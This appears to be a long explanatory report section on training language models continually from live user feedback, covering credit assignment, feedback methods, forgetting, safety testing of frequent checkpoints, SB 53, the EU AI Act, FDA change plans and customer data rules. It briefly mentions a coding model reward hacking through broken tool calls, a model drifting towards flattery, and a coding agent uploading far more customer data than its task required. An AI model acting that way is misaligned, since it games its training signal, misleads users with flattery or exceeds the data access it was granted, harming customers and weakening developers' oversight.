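Other users react without knowing whether the task succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested small language models that worked through 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The 127 runs lasted from two weeks to a year. In a customer service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

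In a shopping test, where the simulated users did know the result, an earlier version of this reader misclassified polite remarks about failures as approval. Three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night's training. With a better reader, most runs stayed stable for two weeks. But no reader can fix the customer service problem, because a user's reaction can't contain information the user didn't have.

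### Which of 200 steps failed?

Suppose an assistant takes 200 steps to organise a conference. At step 120 it misreads a date, and a week later the user writes, "This is a mess." If the complaint counts as a reward of $R = -1$ for the whole task, the policy-gradient update is

$$R \sum_{t=1}^{200} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The same reward multiplies every term, so training makes the 199 sound steps less likely along with the misread date. Working out which actions deserve the reward or the blame is called credit assignment.

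One complaint doesn't contain enough information to pick out one step among 200. *Learning on the Job* describes a bare verdict of success or failure as the weakest feedback a deployment produces. Such a verdict carries at most one bit, and picking out the step takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits.

Averaging over many tasks can supply the rest. Say that taking dates from a summary of an email, instead of the email itself, raises the chance of a complaint from 30% to 35%. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, detecting this takes about

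$$\frac{16 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}344$$

tasks done each way. A code completion model can collect that many comparable cases very quickly, but few assistants organise thousands of similar conferences.

In a constructed task, the developer can rerun the work from a saved state. If most of 16 new attempts from the state after step 100 succeed, the first 100 steps were probably sound. If nearly all attempts from the state after step 150 fail, the decisive error came between those two steps. Halving the range each time finds a single decisive error in about eight rounds, or 128 attempts, and an automatic check can grade them all. Training systems usually just compare several complete attempts at the same task.

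The live conference happens only once, and by the time the user complains, the assistant has already sent the invitations and paid the hotel deposit. With the user's permission, the developer could copy the starting state and rerun the task with a simulated mailbox, but a program or another model would then have to judge the results instead of the user. Cursor trains on live users because it finds people hard to simulate.

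A partial remedy is to score each step as well as the final result. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues use a second model to score each step by what came next, such as an error message or a passed test, and add this score to the final result. They tested this in constructed environments, with eight attempts at each task. An agent that solved problems with software tools scored 0.25 when trained on both signals and 0.19 when trained on final results alone. For an agent that operated a graphical interface, the scores were 0.33 and 0.31, on tasks it had trained on.

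Step scores help less with errors that show up late. A misread date produces no error message at step 121, so the judge would have to detect the mistake without one. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time would also mislabel about ten of the 200 steps.

### Learning from what users write

Written complaints can give much more information than clicks. For example, "You used last year's dates" identifies the mistake and suggests the correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations and had models revise the criticised replies with and without seeing it. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed the problem 70% of the time without the feedback and 89% with it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 26% and 53%. Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its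 judgments on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Those revisions used the feedback within a single conversation. To improve later conversations, training has to put the lesson into the weights. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do this by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output under a more informative prompt. The training system adds the user's next message to the prompt, tells the model to use this future message as a guide, and computes how probable each token of the original reply has become. The model doesn't write a new reply. If a token had probability $p_{\text{before}}$ without the message and has probability $p_{\text{after}}$ with it, given the same earlier tokens of the reply, its score is

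$$\ln \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The score is positive if the follow-up makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that it should have said only YES or NO. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.05. "YES" then scores about +0.25 and the comma about −2.5. Training uses these scores in place of a reward, so the model keeps the answer but learns to stop after it. On average, this has the same effect as training the model to respond as it would have if it had already seen the objection.

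The instruction to use the message as a guide is essential. If the model treated the objection only as evidence about what it had said, the wordy answer would become more probable, because wordy answers tend to provoke such objections. The method therefore needs a model that can interpret a complaint and act on it. A follow-up on another subject, such as a multiplication question after a draft email, barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

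Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 logged conversations with roughly 50,000 user follow-ups. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a selection of the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations that showed signs of feedback. They also trained Qwen3-8B on an equally large random sample from WildChat.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
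|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the selected conversations produced modest but broad gains, and training on the random ones produced smaller gains. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and coding. Training it to imitate the logged replies instead lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' follow-ups rather than from copying the replies.

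Real people wrote the follow-ups in response to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was off-policy. No live users took part, and the researchers tested continual updates only with simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who wanted short, casual answers, the updated Qwen3-4B beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. A malicious user could exploit this fast adaptation, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method doesn't distinguish harmful from helpful feedback.

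*OpenClaw-RL* combines written feedback with a simple score. After each user message, a judge model rates the previous reply as good, bad or neither. If the message contains a correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint, and the system trains the model towards what it would have written with that hint. Wang, Chen and colleagues simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preference that the model had to discover, such as avoiding bold text. When all three trained one shared model, it learned their preferences in about 10 sessions on average, compared with 14 using scores alone and 30 using hints alone. Two systems that stored notes without updating the model took about 15, as did the combined method when each user had a separate model.

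Online Experiential Learning, the method described earlier that learns from text games instead of users, worked better when it extracted lessons from the games before training. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, training on notes drawn from its own games raised a Qwen3 model's win rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, while training on the raw transcripts raised it only to 7.8%. Notes also worked better when they came from the model's own play. In a second game, Dong and colleagues improved a small model from 7.3% to 31.1% with its own notes, but only to 22.7% with notes from a larger model.

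Even accurate feedback may not apply to everyone. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that is useful for answering them but may not suit the next person who asks. A model used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged that only 47.9% of the real feedback they collected should apply to all users who ask the same question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes splitting each message into parts. Corrections that any valid answer would need, such as fixing a wrong fact, change the model's default behaviour. Optional requests, such as asking for an analogy from cooking, train a separate component that decides when a similar refinement is useful. Unrelated requests do not lead to any update.

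Feedback is harder to use when it contradicts the model's own judgement, because the user may have information the model lacks or may be wrong. Wang, Su and colleagues call this the signal-or-noise dilemma and argue that a model can't resolve it using only its own judgement. Their system trains the model directly on groups of conversations where the users' requests are close to what it would have predicted. For the rest, it trains a critic that suggests revisions, so mistaken feedback doesn't directly change how the model answers. In one set of tests based on simulated users, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 74.4 to 77.1, while two standard training methods lowered it to about 70 on the same data.

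Automatic tests may miss improvements made with feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined real conversations in which a revision made with feedback fixed the problem and one made without it did not. A strong model acting as judge preferred the successful revision 34% of the time when the large model had written both versions, and 54% of the time when the small model had. A developer who used such a judge to approve each checkpoint could reject updates that had helped users.

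### Forgetting old skills

Training on new data can damage skills that the data doesn't cover. Live training is especially prone to this because it uses whatever users ask for. If few of them ask about organic chemistry for a month, there will be few rejected answers to show that the model is getting worse at it.

On-policy reinforcement learning reduces this risk. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, either by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and then tested it on unrelated skills. Reinforcement learning left those skills nearly unchanged as the new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but made the model forget much more. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

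They explain the difference by how far training moves the model from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities. Suppose a model gives a short correct answer 50% of the time, a long correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 40% of the time. If reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers equally, the nearest perfect policy keeps their 5-to-1 ratio and gives them 83% and 17%. If every example in a supervised dataset is long, training pushes the long answer towards 100%. The divergences from the original model are

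$$\ln \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 0.51 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 2.30$$

Both models now answer correctly every time, but the second has changed far more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting one.

Further tests support this explanation. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as ordinary reinforcement learning, while an offline method that used wrong answers caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own outputs rather than from penalising mistakes. In a small image-recognition experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to its starting point caused even less forgetting than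 reinforcement learning. Divergence from the starting model accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in that experiment and 71% in the language models.

The finding is encouraging for live on-policy training, but it comes from moderate-sized models, each trained on one task with a reliable reward. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier-scale models, or online training on off-policy data. A live loop also makes many more updates. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so if one update produces a divergence of 0.00001, 100 updates in the same direction produce about 0.1, which takes about three weeks at five hours per update. A developer who compared each checkpoint only with the previous one would see almost no change, so the comparison should also include a fixed older version.

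Longer experiments give mixed results. Kleine Buening and colleagues taught one model three compatible preferences in turn, over 1,500 simulated interactions, and it kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. Kongsilp followed models for longer. With the better method of interpreting users' reactions, four of five shopping runs stayed close to the performance of models trained on true outcomes for the first two weeks. Their performance then declined, although few failed attempts had been accepted as training examples, and by day 60 they were no better than models that had judged their own work. A two-week experiment would have missed this decline, which Kongsilp attributes to a shortage of training examples. These models were tiny and learned mainly by supervised training on their accepted attempts, so a large model trained by reinforcement learning might hold up better.

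### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known argument for continual learning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI is running out of high-quality human data and that imitating people can't take it far beyond what people know. They say synthetic data from any fixed method will also become too easy as models improve. Experience doesn't have this limit, they say, because a more capable agent attempts harder things, which produces more informative data.

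Silver and Sutton also argue that experience provides better rewards. An expert who rates a cake recipe is predicting how the cake will taste, so an agent trained on those ratings can't discover a good recipe that experts underrate. Someone who bakes the cake and eats it can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward because it measures a consequence of the agent's action. This is the strongest reason for a general assistant to learn from users, since only they can say whether a headache went away or an explanation made sense.

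Learning over months could also let an assistant pursue goals that can't be measured in a single conversation, such as better sleep. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, while a fixed model would repeat the mistake until its developer released a new version. Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that correcting a reward by trial and error doesn't guarantee a good one. Among the many possible signals they list are likes, which have already proved a poor guide in chat.

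However, most of this argument concerns experience in general, which doesn't have to come from users. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In this constructed environment, AlphaProof could try the same theorem repeatedly without inconveniencing anyone, and no user had to judge the result because the check was automatic.

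Such environments are still producing gains, as in the recent Grok models. Better models can also help make harder tasks when groups of AI agents build and refine them, as they did for Grok 4.5. This weakens the claim that synthetic data will fall behind, at least where a program can check the answer. This approach helps little with the cake, because a simulated diner can only guess how it tastes.

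Silver and Sutton suggest a way to combine the two sources. A neural network would choose which measurable signals to reward for a given goal, such as heart rate and sleep for fitness, and users' occasional reports of satisfaction would adjust that choice. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of automatic learning. This design doesn't require new weights every few hours, because a developer could collect users' reports for months, correct the reward, and train the next model in constructed environments. Silver and Sutton also count an agent that adapts within its context, without changing its weights, as learning from experience.

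## Testing, law and customer contracts

Even with good feedback from users, a developer that changes its model every few hours has to test each version, account for it to regulators and keep its promises to customers. A fixed checkpoint makes all of this easier. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly describe their tests and reporting rules but don't give them as reasons for avoiding live training, so it is an inference that they are. Developers' promises about customer data are more direct evidence, because they state what the developers won't train on.

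### Testing a model that keeps changing

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the tests the company runs before release. Automated evaluations estimate whether a model has reached a new level of risk in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI also considers experts' attempts to make the model misbehave, and outside evaluations that it calls resource-intensive. A five-hour cycle might leave time for the automated tests but hardly for the experts. During a two-week evaluation, the loop completes

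$$\frac{14 \times 24}{5} \approx 67$$

cycles. When the evaluators report, users have a model 67 updates newer than the one they examined. The developer could release each checkpoint two weeks after training it, but users would then be reacting to a model 67 versions behind the one in training, and the data would be off-policy.

Outside testers also need a model that stays the same while they compare it with others. About a dozen outside companies supplied scores for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 model card. SpaceXAI corrected the card five days after launch, and the corrections still applied to the model people were using, assuming it had not changed. If the model had been updated every five hours, the corrections would have described a model 24 versions old.

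Rare failures are the hardest to test for. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of $n$ clean independent trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs this chance to be at most 5% when $p$ is one in a million:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

A single failure raises the number of trials required from three million to about 4.7 million. Running three million trials requires 2.5 per second over two weeks, or 167 per second over five hours. If each trial is a ten-minute agent session, the developer has to run 100,000 sessions at once for the whole five hours, which leaves no time to train or to collect reactions. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so three million variations on a thousand prompts are much weaker evidence.

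At the 400 million requests a day that Cursor reported for Tab, a one-in-a-million failure would happen 400 times a day. A programmer can ignore most bad completions, but an assistant that can delete files or give advice about medicines could do serious harm if it failed that often.

A loop that updates often also requires many release decisions. If a test wrongly fails 5% of harmless checkpoints, it will wrongly fail about three of the 67. Loosening the test would reduce these false alarms but let more harmful checkpoints through. A five-hour loop produces about 1,750 checkpoints a year. If one in 100 is harmful and the tests catch 90% of those, the loop would release roughly two harmful checkpoints a year. With the same odds, four releases a year would let through one harmful checkpoint every 250 years on average, but each of those releases changes the model far more and is therefore more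 likely to be harmful.

Security is another likely reason to keep training separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tightened the isolation of its training environments, with stronger sandboxes and more controls on internet access. A developer can't seal off a live agent this way, because the agent's training sessions are customers' actual work. OpenAI also requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring uses an estimated 20% as much computing power as the training it covers. In a live loop, the monitoring requirement could extend to ordinary customer sessions.

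### Do small updates need less testing?

A developer could reply that it doesn't have to test every checkpoint from scratch, because each update changes the model only slightly. It can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and examine only the outputs that differ. It can then give the new version to 1% of users, watch for problems, and restore the old version if necessary. Cursor already runs regression tests on each Composer checkpoint.

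This works well for common faults. An hour of 1% of Tab's traffic is about 167,000 requests, so a fault that affects one request in 1,000 would appear about 167 times. A one-in-a-million fault would have only a 15% chance of appearing. A long trial also slows the supply of on-policy data, because 99% of the new data would come from the old checkpoint. Restoring the old weights doesn't recall messages that an agent has already sent.

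The main weakness is that small changes can add up. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a serious error, and each update adds 0.1 percentage points. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting one such rise takes

$$\frac{16 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.001^2} \approx 314{,}000$$

conversations with each version. After 67 updates the error rate is 8.7%, and about 180 conversations with each version would reveal the change, provided the developer compares the current model with the one from two weeks earlier.

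A limit on how far the model may move from a fully tested version would help, but it gives little protection against rare failures. Let $p$ be the tested version's failure rate, $q$ the new version's rate, and $D$ the average KL divergence of the new version from the tested one over the same inputs. Information theory then guarantees that

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\leq\; D$$

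If $p$ is one in a million, a divergence of 0.00001, the size of a single update in the earlier example on forgetting, allows $q$ to reach about eight in a million. A divergence of 0.1, which that example reached after 100 updates in the same direction, allows $q$ to reach about 1.2%. These are worst cases, in which the entire change goes into one kind of failure. Most updates would not do this, but reward hacking can concentrate change in a single behaviour, as when Composer learned to make broken tool calls.

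### When a changed model needs a new assessment

Developers' safety policies don't require a full assessment for every change. OpenAI's framework, which covers its obligations in California and the EU, includes rules for updating the risk report on a model subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI updates the report if it has reason to believe its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, such as after a serious incident or further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

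Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, provides for a risk report every three to six months instead of one for each release. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A risk report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. In 30 days, a training loop that produces a new checkpoint every five hours would produce 144 of them.

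Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also centers on levels of dangerous capability, and the company aims to detect when a model reaches one at any point in its lifecycle.

None of this forbids live training. OpenAI and Anthropic both compare a model with what they have already assessed rather than with the previous checkpoint, so a long series of small gains should eventually call for a new analysis. However, each company decides what counts as "material" or "significant", and it has to keep measuring the live model to know when a new analysis is due. The policies also mainly cover catastrophic risks, so a training loop that slowly made a chatbot more flattering might never trigger a new assessment.

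California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of this into law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, as National Law Review explains, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A completion model fast enough to run at every keystroke was almost certainly trained with far less computation than that, so Cursor could probably have run Tab's loop without being subject to the law.

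California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

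A live loop is therefore possible under SB 53, but the developer has to decide which changes count as substantial. It would have to publish about 1,750 reports a year if every five-hour update counted. If it instead judged each update separately, found none substantial and never considered the total change, the published report could end up describing a very different model from the one in use. A sensible rule would measure change from the last reported version. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, has proposed a similar federal requirement that developers update a model's system card after a substantial modification.

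SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so imprecise wording can lead to a legal dispute. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune (2026), and said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its safety framework. That dispute concerned a single release, but a company that releases several checkpoints a day has more chances to depart from its framework, and its lawyers have less time to review each checkpoint.

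In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A live checkpoint is therefore not automatically a new model that needs new paperwork. But EU rules still require the provider to keep its technical documentation current, and providers of the most capable models must continue to assess and reduce those models' risks. OpenAI's six-monthly check is one way to do this.

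### Approving changes in advance

The AI Act deals with continuous learning more directly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit. If such systems keep learning after release, Article 15 requires their providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring tool that learns from recruiters' choices could shut out applicants from a certain background, just as a recommender can shut out new videos.

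High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale, and Article 43 requires a new one after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider can therefore run a learning loop without a new assessment for each update, but only within limits it has set in advance.

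The Act's original timetable applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There is little practice yet to show how specific a plan must be.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with this approach. Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022 to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their individual and combined benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes under the plan without a new application.

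For software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans, for example, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain the software on images from new types of scanner and release the new version only if it detects at least 92% of strokes in a test of 1,000 stroke cases. Changing the software to look for tumours instead is outside the plan and needs a new application.

The method suits occasional updates better than constant ones. A version that really detects only 91% of strokes would pass a fresh 1,000-case test about one time in seven by luck. A manufacturer that tested one such version a year would seldom release one, but if a loop produced 67 of them in two weeks, about ten would pass. The plan would therefore have to use larger tests, limit the number of attempts, or require several passes in a row.

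A developer could write a similar plan for code completion. It might let live training change which suggestions the model shows and when, set minimum scores on a fixed set of tests, and require a full review once the model differs from the approved version by a set amount. Writing such a plan for a general assistant is harder, because nobody can list in advance everything it might learn from users' reactions. A plan for GPT-4o in April 2025 would have protected users from flattery only if someone had thought to include a test for it. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain in advance which changes they will treat as substantial, but unlike an FDA plan, that explanation doesn't need a regulator's approval.

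### Customers who need the model to stay the same

Companies that build software on a model often depend on details of its behaviour. Suppose an insurer uses one to read 100,000 claims a day and put the results into a fixed format. If an update raises the share of badly formatted results from 0.1% to 1%, formatting failures rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, even if the new model is better at conversation. The insurer may also have to work out why it rejected a claim months earlier, which is easier if it can run the same version again. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model needs to know when that model changes, since the change might require a new conformity assessment.

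For this reason, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have long sold dated versions of their models through their APIs, and customers can "pin" their software to one of them. SpaceXAI makes a related promise in its card for Grok 4.6, to "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". Live training would keep the first part of that promise if it only improved the model, but SpaceXAI would need evidence that each checkpoint was no worse than the last.

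A developer could offer pinned versions and still run a live loop by updating one version continuously and selling a fixed copy of it every few months. But customers on pinned versions supply no on-policy data, and each pinned version needs its own servers. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte of memory, so the developer can't keep hundreds of checkpoints ready for use. Cursor avoided most of these problems by running Composer's loop behind Auto.

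### Data the developer may not keep

Some restrictions on customer data are developers' own stated commitments. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. It also promises not to train on enterprise customers' data unless they explicitly opt in. Live training is incompatible with zero retention because the developer must keep the prompt and output at least until the user has reacted and the training step is complete.

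An opt-in rule allows live training, but the data may be unrepresentative. If only 5% of business customers agree, their reactions shape the model for everyone. Hospitals and banks are probably among the least likely to agree, so the data would underrepresent work in which mistakes are especially serious.

Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Anthropic began keeping user data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to support its safety work, even though several enterprise customers had zero-retention agreements. Thirty days would be long enough for a five-hour training loop, but keeping data for safety monitoring doesn't give a company permission to train on it.

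OpenAI announced a different solution in August 2026. Its automated systems look for misuse across a customer's related requests, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of any alert. For a live training loop, sending back only a reward would not be enough, because the policy-gradient formula also requires the situation and the output, which consist of the customer's text. The customer's computers could calculate the gradient only if they had a copy of the model's weights, which a frontier developer is unlikely to share.

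Mishandling data is especially harmful when a coding agent does it, because it can read entire projects. Axios reports that in one test, SpaceXAI's Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes its task required. SpaceXAI wiped the customer data, but in July it was still unclear how many users were affected, whether anyone had accessed their files, and how customers could verify the deletion.

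Cursor has much to lose from such mistakes. Its customers include 67% of the Fortune 500, according to The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees*. Cursor promises not to train on customer data if the user turns on Privacy Mode, according to a June 2026 copy of its data policy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. In July Cursor added SpaceXAI to the list of providers whose own documentation users should review.

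In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor engineers had discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that Cursor was developing for SpaceX's AI unit. The investigation doesn't establish that any confidential data was misused, and neither company appears to have published a response. The Next Web describes rules that let the two companies share data and code before their merger, but only for training models together.

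If confidential data enters a training set by mistake, a fast training loop makes the error harder to correct. A developer preparing a batch run can search the dataset for weeks before training starts, but in a five-hour loop the data may have influenced a released model before anyone asks about it.

### Removing a person's data from the weights

Deleting a record from a database does not remove what a model has learned from it. People in the EU have a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, though it is unsettled how far this right extends to a model's weights. The technical problem is easiest to see by writing the current weights as the starting weights plus all the updates since:

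$$\theta_K = \theta_0 + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient from update $k$ and $\eta$ is the step size. If a user's session contributed to update 10, subtracting that contribution does not remove all of the session's influence, because the training system calculated update 11 and every later update from weights that the session had already changed.

With batch retraining, the developer can delete the session and train again from $\theta_0$ on the remaining data. This is expensive, but it removes the session's influence completely, and the developer can often wait until the next planned run. A live loop can't repeat its history. After update 10, other users were reacting to outputs from a model that the session had influenced, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to a model without that influence. The developer could go back to checkpoint 9 and retrain on the remaining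 logs, but this data would be off-policy. If the session was three months old, the developer would have to redo or abandon about 440 updates.

One session among the 40,000 in an update usually leaves little trace, except when the output contains something private. If an agent writes a customer's password into a configuration file and the customer keeps the file, the reward is positive, so training makes that exact text more likely in similar situations. Developers can reduce this risk by removing passwords and personal details before training and by limiting how much any one customer contributes. They can also start each major version from a base model that was not trained on the live data, as Cursor appears to have done with Composer 2.5. This removes the influence of every session in the earlier loop, including the useful ones.
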